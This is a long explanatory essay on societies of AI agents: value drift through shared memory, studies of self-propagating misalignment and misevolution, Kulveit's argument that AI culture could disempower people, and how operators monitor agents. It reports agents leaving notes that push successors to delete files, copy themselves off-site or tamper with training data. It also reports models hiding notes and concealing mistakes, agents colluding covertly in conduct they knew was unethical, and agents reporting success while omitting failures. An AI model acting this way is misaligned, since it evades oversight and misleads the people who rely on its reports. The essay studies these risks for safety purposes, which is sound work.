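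The team also mistook human-prompted behavior for autonomous behavior at first. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking. The team made this mistake with only six agents on its own server, so readers of Moltbook had little chance of avoiding it.

### AI Village

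AI Digest has run AI Village since April 2025, giving a changing group of agents a shared chat and real email accounts. AI Digest's staff set the goals. The first was to raise money for charity, and the four agents then taking part raised about $2,000.

Most of the failures that reached outsiders did so by email. In late 2025, several Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. AI Digest found that most of them contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails reached nobody.

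That December, the staff gave the agents the goal of performing random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent sent an unsolicited thank-you note to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, who responded furiously in public. The staff had also supplied the email account, and a single agent working alone could have sent the same note. AI Digest then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email.

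## Can a society that starts with good values lose them?

Much of the misconduct in Emergence World, on Moltbook and in *Agents of Chaos* began with something a person wrote. But even if developers pick a well-behaved model, write sensible instructions and leave the society alone, it could still undergo value drift, in which what the agents pursue or permit gradually moves away from what the developers intended.

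If the agents' weights stay fixed, a society's values can drift only through memory and shared files. If the agents retrain on their own output, the weights change too. Anyone trying to undo the drift still has the original model if the weights were fixed, but after retraining they have it only if somebody saved a copy.

### How a rare value could spread through memory

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes in four steps how the first kind of drift might work. ("Memetic" describes ideas that spread by copying.)

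1. Developers give agents a long-term memory because it makes them more useful. This may be a store of notes, but a shared codebase or a company's chat history can do the same job.
2. A model that nearly always behaves well still has an unwanted disposition now and then. In Redwood's example, an agent occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems.
3. Usually the thought disappears with the session. Once in a while, though, an agent writes a note meant to make later agents care about the same thing.
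4. Later agents read the note. Some take up the concern and write notes of their own, until it is common and strong enough that agents act on it, perhaps by secretly tampering with the data used to train future models.

An agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to write to its successors, while one that cares only about its current task does not. Memory is therefore more likely to pass on dispositions concerned with the future. Many of these are dangerous, because an agent with long-term aims has a reason to seek influence.

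Memory could also spread a model's behaviour beyond the situations that trigger it. Redwood Research considers it fairly unlikely that training alone produces a model that works against its developers everywhere. A model that does so only in a few unusual situations is more plausible, and it could start behaving the same way in ordinary situations after reading notes it wrote in the unusual ones.

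Safety tests before release could easily miss this. Suppose the disposition appears in one session in 10,000. A test of 1,000 separate sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a deployment of a million sessions will contain about 100 cases, and in each one the agent could leave a note. Testers could fill a memory with invented notes and see how agents respond, but they can't easily reproduce the long history in which agents read, kept and rewrote some notes and ignored others.

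The weak point in this argument is that agents with good values can care about the future too. An agent that wants its successors to be honest has as much reason to leave them a note as one that wants them to seize power. If the society starts out well, most of the agents writing and reading the notes will have good values. For bad values to displace good ones, the agents that hold them would have to write more notes or more persuasive ones, or the bad values would have to go unnoticed. They might go unnoticed if they looked reasonable, and Redwood concedes that the motives in its own example may be justifiable.

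In 2025, the idea that an AI society could start with good values and lose them was speculation. Redwood Research said it had seen no clear, concrete examples and didn't know what kind of memory the values would spread through.

### What researchers have found since

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested the third step and part of the fourth. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first, a prompt gave the agent an unwanted disposition that it could not yet act on. In the second, an agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task had the means to act on it. Only the memory connected the two sessions.

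In one scenario, the first agent came to see a folder of documents as a security hazard. It could only read files, so it left a note saying the folder should be deleted. The second agent, whose job was to save some changes to the team's code, read the note and deleted the folder, which held the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

The researchers tried 11 models, and at least one scenario worked on each. Across the ten models they could test fully, the second agent carried out the unwanted action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only values and character. The latter rate ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first agent had an ordinary prompt, the second agent never carried out the action.

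The 58% figure is weak evidence of what agents would do unasked, because some of those prompts told the agent to record its goal for later sessions. The 18% figure is more informative, but the method raised it, because an automated search looked for a prompt that produced the behaviour in each model and scenario. A prompt about character can also come close to an instruction. One included the line "You keep working notes on what an environment permits". Das and colleagues say their results show that agents can do this, not how often they would.

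They also measured how long such a note keeps its effect by running up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two. In eight of the ten combinations of model and scenario they tested, the sessions in between added many notes of their own. In five of those eight, the original note still worked nearly every time it could, including two cases where it sat beneath roughly 10,000 words of other notes.

In the other three scenarios, which were the most harmful in that test, the effect faded. In one, the note called for the model to copy itself to an outside computer. The agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning to the memory, and later agents stopped acting on the note. Nobody had asked for the warning, which is some evidence that agents can protect good values through the same memory that spreads bad ones.

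Similarly, in the main experiment, blatantly harmful goals got through in 48% of runs, compared with 68% for goals that were wrong only in context, such as softening a user's email against her wishes or reporting a success without mentioning the failures around it. A society that starts with good values is therefore more likely to pick up bad habits that look like good practice than to adopt an open plan for sabotage.

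A note can also affect a model that would rarely have written it. In the self-copying scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol took the unwanted action in one of eight runs when another copy of itself had written the note, but in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. These samples are small, but if the result holds up, the model most inclined to leave such notes may matter more to whether the unwanted action happens than the model that reads them, both in a mixed population and after an upgrade.

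None of this shows a value spreading the way Redwood Research described. In the 100-session test, every session loaded the same memory, and agents could add to it but not delete anything, so the note lasted without agents having to pass it on. The second agent also only had to perform one action, and an agent can follow a note that seems to come from a trusted predecessor without adopting that predecessor's values.

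When each agent has its own memory, a goal may spread less easily because agents have to adopt it one at a time. Das and colleagues cite a study of "mind viruses", ideas that researchers had optimised to spread between agents, in which a short warning in the agents' prompts gave almost complete protection. They expect notes in a shared memory to be harder to guard against, because agents treat them as their own earlier work. Screening the notes before storage reduced the problem but did not end it. Removing the memory tool also helped only partly, because agents could still leave ordinary files.

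Das and colleagues list examples from outside such experiments. An early version of Claude Opus 4 left "hidden notes to future instances of itself", and OpenAI models slipped unauthorised instructions, including instructions to conceal mistakes, into the summaries they wrote to continue long tasks.

The largest case dates from July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found a way to share notes, and that over 90% of those active at the height of the episode joined in conduct they recognised as unethical. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had already left notes for one another during training in May. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the published reports as clear evidence that goals passed between separate runs. Goals may have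 passed between runs, but many of these agents were stuck on impossible tasks and wanted the same way out before they made contact. The notes certainly spread methods and a willingness to use them, but it is harder to tell whether they changed what any agent valued.

Redwood's argument also requires models to think about their successors unprompted. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that one current model occasionally reasons about how its actions in training will shape later models. It was protecting goals that its developers seemed to want, but the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

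### Learning the wrong lesson from experience

Memory can make agents less safe even if no agent has a bad goal. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and turn its attempts into written strategies. They then asked it to write malicious software. Adding the strategies to its prompt cut the share of requests it refused from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share it fulfilled from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter.

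Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience. A page of coding advice may make the next request look like another coding job. But they compared an agent with strategies to one without, so any long block of text might have had a similar effect. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing biased memories with neutral ones. The biased memories made every model use its tools worse, even when they were a small share of the memories the agent retrieved.

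Agents can also learn bad behavior from feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a record of past actions and how well people had received them, followed by a new request for which the usually successful action was wrong. In one medical case, an agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Across seven models, agents made this kind of mistake in 71.8% of cases on average, and they never made it without the record. The researchers had written most of the records by hand to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the figure measures how readily models take such shortcuts but not how often they would encounter them in practice.

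In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 interactions and was tested after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to please people. Each test had only ten questions, so the exact timing is unreliable. But one undeserved high rating was enough to change the agent's behaviour, and the test at round 50 gave no warning.

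Shao and colleagues reduced both problems by adding a single instruction that told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. The coding agent then fulfilled 13.1% of the malicious requests instead of 20.6%, and the rate of bad shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both rates were still higher than without memory.

Agents can also distort their memories by repeatedly summarising them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can strengthen a mild preference. "Usually likes short replies" might become "wants short replies" and later "never send a long reply", even though each version is a fair summary of the last. The example is an illustration rather than a measured result, but the danger is plausible for agents that summarise their own work, as those in AI Village do.

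A group can even become less safe when its members don't change. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues used software to find the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming problems. The result was three independent attempts, followed by a step that chose among them. Under this arrangement, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and refusals are short. If each attempt still refused 36.3% of the time, and the group refused only when all three did, it would refuse 0.363³ of requests, or about 4.8%. That is close to the observed 5.6%, so the new arrangement can explain nearly the whole decline.

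### The claim that drift is inevitable

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* claims to prove that an AI society that retrains on its own interactions cannot keep evolving, stay completely isolated and always remain safe at the same time.

The proof starts from an imaginary ideal, written π*, which assigns each possible text the probability it would have if a model met human standards perfectly. Nobody can write π* down or sample from it. It serves only as a reference. In round t, the society produces each text z with probability Pₜ(z), and the paper measures its distance from safety as

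D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)],

with the sum taken over all texts. The result, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the society matches the ideal. It becomes large when the society rarely produces something that the ideal would produce often.

Self-evolution means that in each round the society generates N sample texts, which it may filter itself, and every agent retrains to make those texts more likely. Isolation means that no person corrects the agents and no outside data comes in, so the next set of weights depends on human standards only through the current set.

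The first part of the argument uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Copying a photocopy can't restore detail that the photocopy has lost, and in the same way retraining in isolation can't recover information about human standards that the weights no longer contain. If Θₜ stands for all the agents' weights in round t, and I for the amount of information that two things share, then

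I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

Information about rare behaviours might get lost because a finite sample can miss them. If a behaviour has probability p, then N samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With 1,000 samples, a behaviour with probability 1 in 1,000 is absent about 37% of the time, and one with probability 5 in 1,000 is absent about 0.7% of the time. If those probabilities stayed constant for 20 rounds, the rarer behaviour would almost certainly be absent at least once, and the other would have about a one in eight chance of being absent at least once.

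A round of training may contain no examples of a rare safe behaviour, such as refusing an unusual but dangerous request. Nothing in that round then directly maintains the behaviour. The paper assumes that it becomes less likely as a result, which makes the next round more likely to miss it too. Over many rounds, the society would lose one rare safe behaviour after another.

### Where the proof falls short

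The inequality rules out a gain in information but doesn't require a loss. A society could keep a frozen copy of the original model, which would preserve everything the society knew about human standards at the start. Agents could check each round's samples against this copy without letting in new information, so the society would still be isolated. The proof excludes this only because its update rule makes every agent retrain in every round, a requirement that isn't part of the three properties being tested. The paper itself recommends regularly comparing the agents with the original model and returning to an earlier version if they have drifted too far.

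A model can have information about human standards and still be unsafe. One that always gave the worst possible answer would need as much of this information as one that always gave the best.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* derives the loss from an added assumption that a behaviour fades when the samples miss both the behaviour and everything in its "neighbourhood". It leaves open how large a neighbourhood is, which matters a great deal because practice at refusing one dangerous request can help a model refuse others. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each round has 1,000 samples. If close relatives bring the total to 5 in 1,000, the chance of a round with no relevant example falls from 37% to 0.7%. With 10,000 samples per round, even the behaviour on its own would be missed only about once in 22,000 rounds. The proof also allows the society to use its own filter to keep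 rare refusals in the training data.

Sampling also loses rare harmful behaviour as easily as rare safe behaviour, and most harmful behaviour is rare in a society that starts with good values. The proof gives no reason to expect safe behaviour to be lost more than harmful behaviour.

The measure of safety can also rank a society that does harm above one that doesn't. Suppose the ideal response to dangerous requests is a plain refusal half the time and a refusal with helpful advice the other half. One society refuses plainly 99% of the time, refuses with advice 1% of the time and never does harm. Another gives each kind of refusal 40% of the time and helps with the dangerous request the other 20%. With natural logarithms, the first society's distance from the ideal is 1.61 and the second's is 0.22, so the second counts as much safer.

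The paper acknowledges that its measure can rise either because harmful texts become more common or because safe ones become less varied. The formal result therefore doesn't establish that an isolated society becomes harmful. It is also weaker than the summary at the top of the paper, which calls the combination "impossible". The result is that such a society "typically" moves away from the ideal, provided that it reaches a stage where parts of the safe behaviour have become very rare.

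### What happened when models retrained themselves

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* also reports experiments with small societies of agents on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, over 20 rounds. In one version, one agent wrote questions, another learned to answer them, and both retrained. The researchers gave the agents 50 harmful requests, each with text from an automated attack designed to overcome refusals. The average harm score of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). The agents also did worse on an 817-question test of truthfulness. In a second version, the agents stored summaries of their discussions instead of retraining. Their resistance to the attack declined more slowly than in the first version, but their truthfulness declined faster.

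These results only weakly support the proof. A starting score of 3.6 means the attack was already getting seriously harmful answers, so the society hardly had good values at the start. No comparison group went through the same rounds with outside correction, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline. The society that stored summaries also got worse without the retraining that the proof is about.

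Moltbook doesn't test the theorem. People shaped much of what its agents posted, so it wasn't the closed community the paper describes, and the agents weren't retrained on their posts. Some of the paper's examples also have more ordinary explanations. One agent repeatedly posted the same compliment, beginning "Insightful architecture", under a call to overthrow humanity. A spam script would have produced the same comments, but the paper treats them as a collapse of language comparable to the heat death of the universe.

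Shao and colleagues provide better evidence on retraining. They tested models from three self-training methods and found that safety generally declined. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Its safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, whereas the customer-service agent failed suddenly. The decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In another method, an agent learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites.

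Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants, so they had less safety to lose. The computer-using agent is a closer example of a system losing good values. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

The evidence supports the milder claim that a model tends to become less cautious when it trains for a long time on tasks that never call for caution. This is a reason to include safety examples in every round of training, but it doesn't prove that self-training must fail. The finding also comes from models that trained largely by themselves, and models in a group could lose caution faster or more slowly.

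Comparing a retrained society with a frozen copy of the original model would show that the society had changed, but not whether the change was bad. Any society that learns will change, sometimes by correcting the original model's mistakes, and it may face situations that the original model handles poorly. Somebody has to decide which changes to keep, and if the retrained agents decide, they will use standards that may have drifted.

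## Could a culture formed among AIs harm people outside the experiment?

An AI society whose values have drifted is first a problem for the people who run it. It can harm others only if one of its actions, texts or agents gets outside the experiment. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, has made the best-known argument that AI culture could endanger people in general. His argument concerns a world full of AIs rather than one experiment, but it explains why a culture among AIs might harm people more than any human culture has.

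### Ideas that kill their hosts

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit starts from the same account of variation, transmission and selection as Brinkmann and colleagues. Until now ideas have needed human brains to spread, which has ruled out some so completely that nobody notices they are missing, such as cake recipes that are millions of words long or that kill the cook.

Kulveit's main example comes from southern Africa. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman called Nongqawuse had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. As far as he can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it destroyed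 the community that believed it.

Epidemiologists describe a similar limit on disease. Suppose a carrier infects b others a year, recovers (or dies of something else) at a rate of d a year, and dies of the infection at a rate of v a year. On average, each carrier then infects

R = b / (d + v)

others, and the infection spreads only if R is above 1. Now treat a belief the same way. If each believer converts 0.3 people a year and would normally keep the belief for ten years (d = 0.1), a harmless belief has an R of 3 and spreads. A belief that kills its holders after a year on average (v = 1) has an R of about 0.27 and dies out. Lasting ideologies can still be terrible, but Kulveit observes that the worst of them tend to direct their harm at outsiders.

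The limit fails when the victims aren't the carriers. A virus that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to another, because deaths in the second species hardly affect its spread. In the formula, v counts only the deaths of carriers, so if an idea spreads between AIs, R stays at 3 however many people it kills. Kulveit concludes that such a culture "could be arbitrarily bad for humans", but he doesn't expect a repeat of the cattle-killing. He thinks ideas are more likely to succeed if they persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them through AIs.

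### The wider argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had already made a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the essay develops one part of it. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, and the paper suggests that this dependence may matter more. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, but that reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from AI companies' profits.

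As AIs take over the work, people lose both kinds of influence. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AIs may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did. Problems in one system spread to the others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. At the end of this process, which doesn't require any AI to rebel, people could no longer command resources or affect what happens, and might struggle even to feed themselves.

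In Kulveit's account, cultural selection starts to favour whatever AIs find easy to understand and pass on. Culture also changes faster, so people have less time to build resistance to harmful ideas. Kulveit thinks fixing the economy and the state would not be enough, because culture shapes what people want. He writes that the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle if they had held a vote. He also expects people to feel fine about being disempowered, because the culture around them will contain explanations of why it is good.

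This argument is about a whole society handing its work to machines, and it does not imply that 50 agents in a closed simulation threaten anyone.

### Would such a culture be hostile or just indifferent?

Readers of Kulveit's essay objected that removing a pressure towards human welfare doesn't create a pressure against it. The formula supports their objection, because if human deaths don't affect R, an idea that kills people spreads no better than one that leaves them alone. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees in *Persona Parasitology* that it is unclear whether ideas that spread without people would become harmful to them. He suspects they might, because many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since animal viruses that infect people harmlessly get little attention.

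Kulveit's favoured scenario partly avoids this objection. If human money and computers help an idea spread among AIs, then b rises with the amount that people give, and selection favours ideas that lead people to give more. But part of the limit remains while AIs depend on people to pay for electricity and repair the machines, because an idea that ruined everyone would then stop spreading. This protects people as a group only while that dependence lasts, and it does little for an individual who is persuaded to hand over their savings.

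Another reader said that the argument proves too much, because most of the world's ideas spread without any help from the Xhosa, yet there are more than nine million Xhosa today. The comparison isn't exact, because ideas that spread among other people have to suit the need to eat, sleep and raise children, which the Xhosa share and AIs don't. The history of minority cultures isn't very comforting either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists are flourishing while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Still, the objection shows that a group can survive even when most ideas no longer depend on it.

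A third reader compared AI culture to social media, which spreads ideas whether or not the believers stay sane, and whose results have been bad but not catastrophic. This reader put the chance of an existentially bad outcome at perhaps 10%, assuming that people have trustworthy AI advisers. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because people still do most of the believing and reposting on social media.

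Critics also asked how this would happen in practice, and Kulveit listed several possibilities. People might decide that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources, or "merge" with AIs and become their puppets. They might retreat into machines that supply constant pleasure, accept ever tighter limits on their freedom in the name of preventing harm, or make sacrifices for an ideology that supposedly solves morality. One critic found the list helpful but thought most of it described people spending their resources badly, as they already do, rather than a new kind of catastrophe.

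Nearly everything on the list involves persuading very large numbers of people, and some readers doubted that AIs could do so without superhuman powers of persuasion. Another reader replied that the philosopher William MacAskill has no such powers, yet his ideas have led many people to give away money and change careers. I think this example shows that ordinary persuasion can move a committed minority, which is far easier than persuading humanity as a whole.

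### What spreads best among agents

Even if AI culture no longer has to keep people alive, the models may refuse to pass on ideas that harm people, because developers train them to treat people decently.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) comes closest to testing this. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them started with a prompt that gave it an ideology and told it to spread the ideology by direct message. In another, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost everything except their files before the next meeting. A language model rewrote the starting prompts over several generations, based on how well each version had spread.

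Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted a love of whales but not the belief that AIs should dominate people. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model did adopt that belief, so resistance to harmful ideas depends on the model.

Ideas also changed as agents reworded them, often into something the next agent would accept more easily. A message about American dominance became a message about the importance of Linux and a common type of computer chip. A campaign for AI rights became apolitical advice to treat the next agent as real. These changes fit a suggestion from another of Kulveit's readers that AI culture will favour whatever models tend to repeat, however odd, and will mostly have little to do with people.

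But some of the evolved prompts included instructions to copy the text word for word, which largely stopped this softening. The filter could also weaken in a society that retrains on its own output.

### Hanson's case for competition

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry, that human culture now faces too little selection. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that the world has fewer distinct cultures than a few centuries ago, that these cultures face weaker pressure to work well, and that their norms change faster from within. As a result, norms may drift away from what helps a society last. He sees falling birth rates as one effect of this drift and expects a shrinking population to bring innovation to a halt.

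Digital minds might escape this problem. Because making more of them would be quick, Hanson expects their wages to fall to subsistence level, where poverty could destroy groups with unhelpful norms, as it once did among humans. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes capitalism will eliminate such groups, provided that people don't shield AIs from the market out of love or tie them to human culture out of fear. He therefore sees strict control over AI culture as a downside of AI safety.

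Hanson and Kulveit both expect selection to shape AI culture, but they disagree about who would benefit. A reader of Hanson's second essay objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether". If so, Hanson's cure is the process that Kulveit fears. Hanson warns that people could suffer if digital minds revolted against something like slavery. That is a reason to avoid harsh control, but it doesn't show that AI cultures in open competition would keep serving people who were no longer useful customers.

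Current experiments barely test either view. Operators fund a simulated town regardless of its culture, and a two-week run gives competition little time to favor some cultures over others.

### Out through the tools

A single experiment can harm outsiders only if the society produces something harmful and that thing gets out. An idea also has to influence people or agents who don't share the history behind it. Harmful things can get out in four main ways.

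A culture formed among AIs could harm outsiders most directly through a live connection, where an agent forms a plan, calls a tool, and a real system carries out the request. In *Mind Viruses*, the agents that had come to love whales wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but they had no email. The agents in AI Village did have email, and they sent unwanted messages to strangers.

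Agents can also do damage by posting confidential information. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. They included passwords, keys to software accounts and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, all on public pages. A stranger who found one that worked could have used the account or emptied the wallet.

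Harm through tools is well documented, but most of the documented cases are mistakes by individual agents. The evidence that a shared belief can cause such harm comes from experiments. When a belief in AI supremacy spread through a group of Gemini agents, they often left scripts on the machine to keep the ideology going. In one of 20 trials, the agents also tried to write their slogan into the settings of the cloud service that hosted them, but this did no real damage.

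### Out through the readers

An AI society without tools can still affect people who read what it writes. Moltbook's religion, which has a lobster god, reached a large audience this way through outlets such as Fortune (2026), though people can read about a religion without adopting it.

The clearest case of readers acting on such text is Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by the researcher Andy Ayrey. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, Ayrey trained it partly on conversations from Infinite Backrooms, his project in which AIs talk to each other, and gave it an account on X in June 2024. It began to preach a religion based on an obscene internet meme. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the meme, the bot endorsed it, and the coin's market value reached $450 million. *Truth Terminal*, a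 reconstruction of the events, later put the value at over $1 billion. (That is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and far more than buyers had actually paid.)

Here text from AIs shaped a new model, and that model's text influenced people and moved money. But people helped at every step. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey explains that he chose among the bot's possible outputs, and traders created and promoted the coin. The interview also describes the training text as conversations with a modified version of Claude, so it isn't clear how much came from AIs talking among themselves.

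People can also carry an idea from one AI to another. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found users posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be conscious and were obsessed with spirals. The posts included "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar characters, and "spores", files that let a particular character continue on another model. The pattern became much more common in April 2025, mostly among users of ChatGPT 4o.

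Lopez thinks many cases were harmless but most were not, mainly because the characters reinforced false beliefs. She writes that the cases ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She went looking for such accounts, so her work can't show how common the harm was. The characters also arose in private chats between a person and a chatbot. The cases show that people will spread an AI's ideas, but not that an AI society has produced any worth worrying about.

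Douglas uses the biology of parasites to predict which of these characters will do the most harm. One that depends on a long relationship does better if its user stays well, while one that only needs its user to upload a manifesto can do more damage and still spread. He expected distinct types to appear within about a year and wrote that if the characters still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against his theory.

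### Out through the training data

Some of the manifestos that Lopez found were explicitly meant for future models. Such text can reach the next model if someone publishes a transcript, a web crawler collects it, and the developer doesn't filter it out. Training on it then makes that model a little more likely to write the same sort of thing.

Text about AIs may affect the models trained on it more than an equal amount of other text would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, stories about badly behaved AIs add to the characters a model could play.

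The best-documented example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes threatening character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered later training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, writes like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. They consider the harm small, and Sydney came from conversations with people rather than from a society of agents.

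Brach and colleagues tested a society's output directly by training an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the Moltbook posts. Under the heaviest training, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. The score of a control copy trained on the same number of Reddit posts fell to 21.4%. On a separate measure of alignment, scored out of 100, medium training lowered the model's score from 93 to 80 with Moltbook posts and to 75 with Reddit posts. The damage seems to come from social media text in general, and Brach and colleagues call Moltbook more of a "slopocalypse" than a special danger.

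In ordinary training the posts would also be heavily diluted. They contain about 23 million words and symbols, roughly two parts in a million of a training set of ten trillion. Dilution doesn't protect a model completely, because Douglas points to research on data poisoning (planting text to corrupt a model) in which the amount of text needed did not grow with the size of the training set. But poisoners choose text for its effect, and a society's transcripts would have that effect only by accident.

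### Out through reused agents

An experimenter might also take an agent from one society, with its memories, and put it to work somewhere else. In the closest real case, the spores that Lopez describes, users moved a character to a new model by copying a file, though the character had not come from an experimental society.

*Mind Viruses* suggests which files would be risky to copy. Each agent in the paired experiment had an identity file, modelled on OpenClaw's, whose contents entered the prompt at the start of every session. Agents passed the idea on in 55% of meetings when it was in their identity file, and in 17% when it was only in another file. In the second case, agents that failed to pass it on had usually ignored it or never brought it up. Copying an identity file is therefore much more likely to spread an idea than copying ordinary notes, though notes can spread one too.

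### How bad could it get?

These routes lead to harm on very different scales.

| Scale | What the agents would need to do | What they would need to reach | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local damage | Misuse an ordinary tool | One account, inbox or set of files | Passwords posted on Moltbook |
| Influence on people or later models | Write text that others want to repeat | A large audience or a training set | Truth Terminal, Sydney |
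| Catastrophe | Defeat efforts to stop them, or persuade people not to try | Systems that many lives depend on, or a large share of the AIs that run them | None |

One careless agent can cause local damage without any shared culture. A shared habit makes the damage worse because many agents repeat the same mistake. Influencing people takes more skill, but models from 2023 and 2024 were already skilled enough to do it when people found their output entertaining and passed it on.

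The agents could in principle cause a sudden catastrophe if they could overpower the people trying to stop them. The danger would then come mainly from their abilities and access, and the culture would matter because it gave them the motive. A catastrophe could also develop more slowly through other AIs. This would require an idea to leave the experiment, spread among agents that do important work, and stay harmful as it spread.

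Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rough condition for that kind of spread. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea keeps spreading when each agent meets more than 1/p others. At 55%, the threshold is fewer than two others, which is worryingly low. If 80% of agents refused the idea outright, the threshold would rise to 1/(0.55 × 0.2), or about nine.

Spreading an idea was much harder in practice. The researchers built a copy of Moltbook and tried to evolve an idea that would spread through its posts, but failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and the idea got lost among other posts. The researchers had moderate success on one model only after adding a malicious program that overwrote each agent's identity file. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. Some agents with a short warning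 in their identity file resisted the idea and persuaded infected agents to delete it. The team calls the risk "real but currently limited".

Better models don't automatically remove the risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all the self-spreading instructions, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Idle agents and those with no defined identity were the most susceptible, while agents with work to do often forgot to pass the idea on. How far an idea spreads therefore depends heavily on which agents encounter it outside the experiment. The same leaked transcript could do more harm in a few years if many more agents are reading one another's messages and rewriting their own instructions.

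## How well can people tell what such a society is doing?

People can keep a harmful idea from leaving an experiment only if they notice it. Agents do nearly everything in text and an operator can store all of it, which gives observers one advantage over anyone who studies a human town.

### What an operator can record

In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues logged every action, line of dialogue, memory entry, vote, proposal and tool call. Operators can often also store a model's reasoning text, the notes it writes before it acts. Outsiders can see much less. On Moltbook, they could read the posts but not the owners' instructions to their agents, so they had to guess which posts people had prompted.

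Reasoning text is useful because a model often works out a plan there before carrying it out. But in a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that a model may act on a different strategy from the one it wrote down. They still count reasoning text among the best tools available, partly because models can't solve some problems without writing out the steps.

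Even a complete record may not explain what happened, because the reasoning behind a group's decision is scattered across several agents' logs. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village in mid-2025, when an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent found no list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, while people kept telling them it wasn't real. In a log, the key step of creating the empty file would have looked routine.

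### How many people would it take to read everything?

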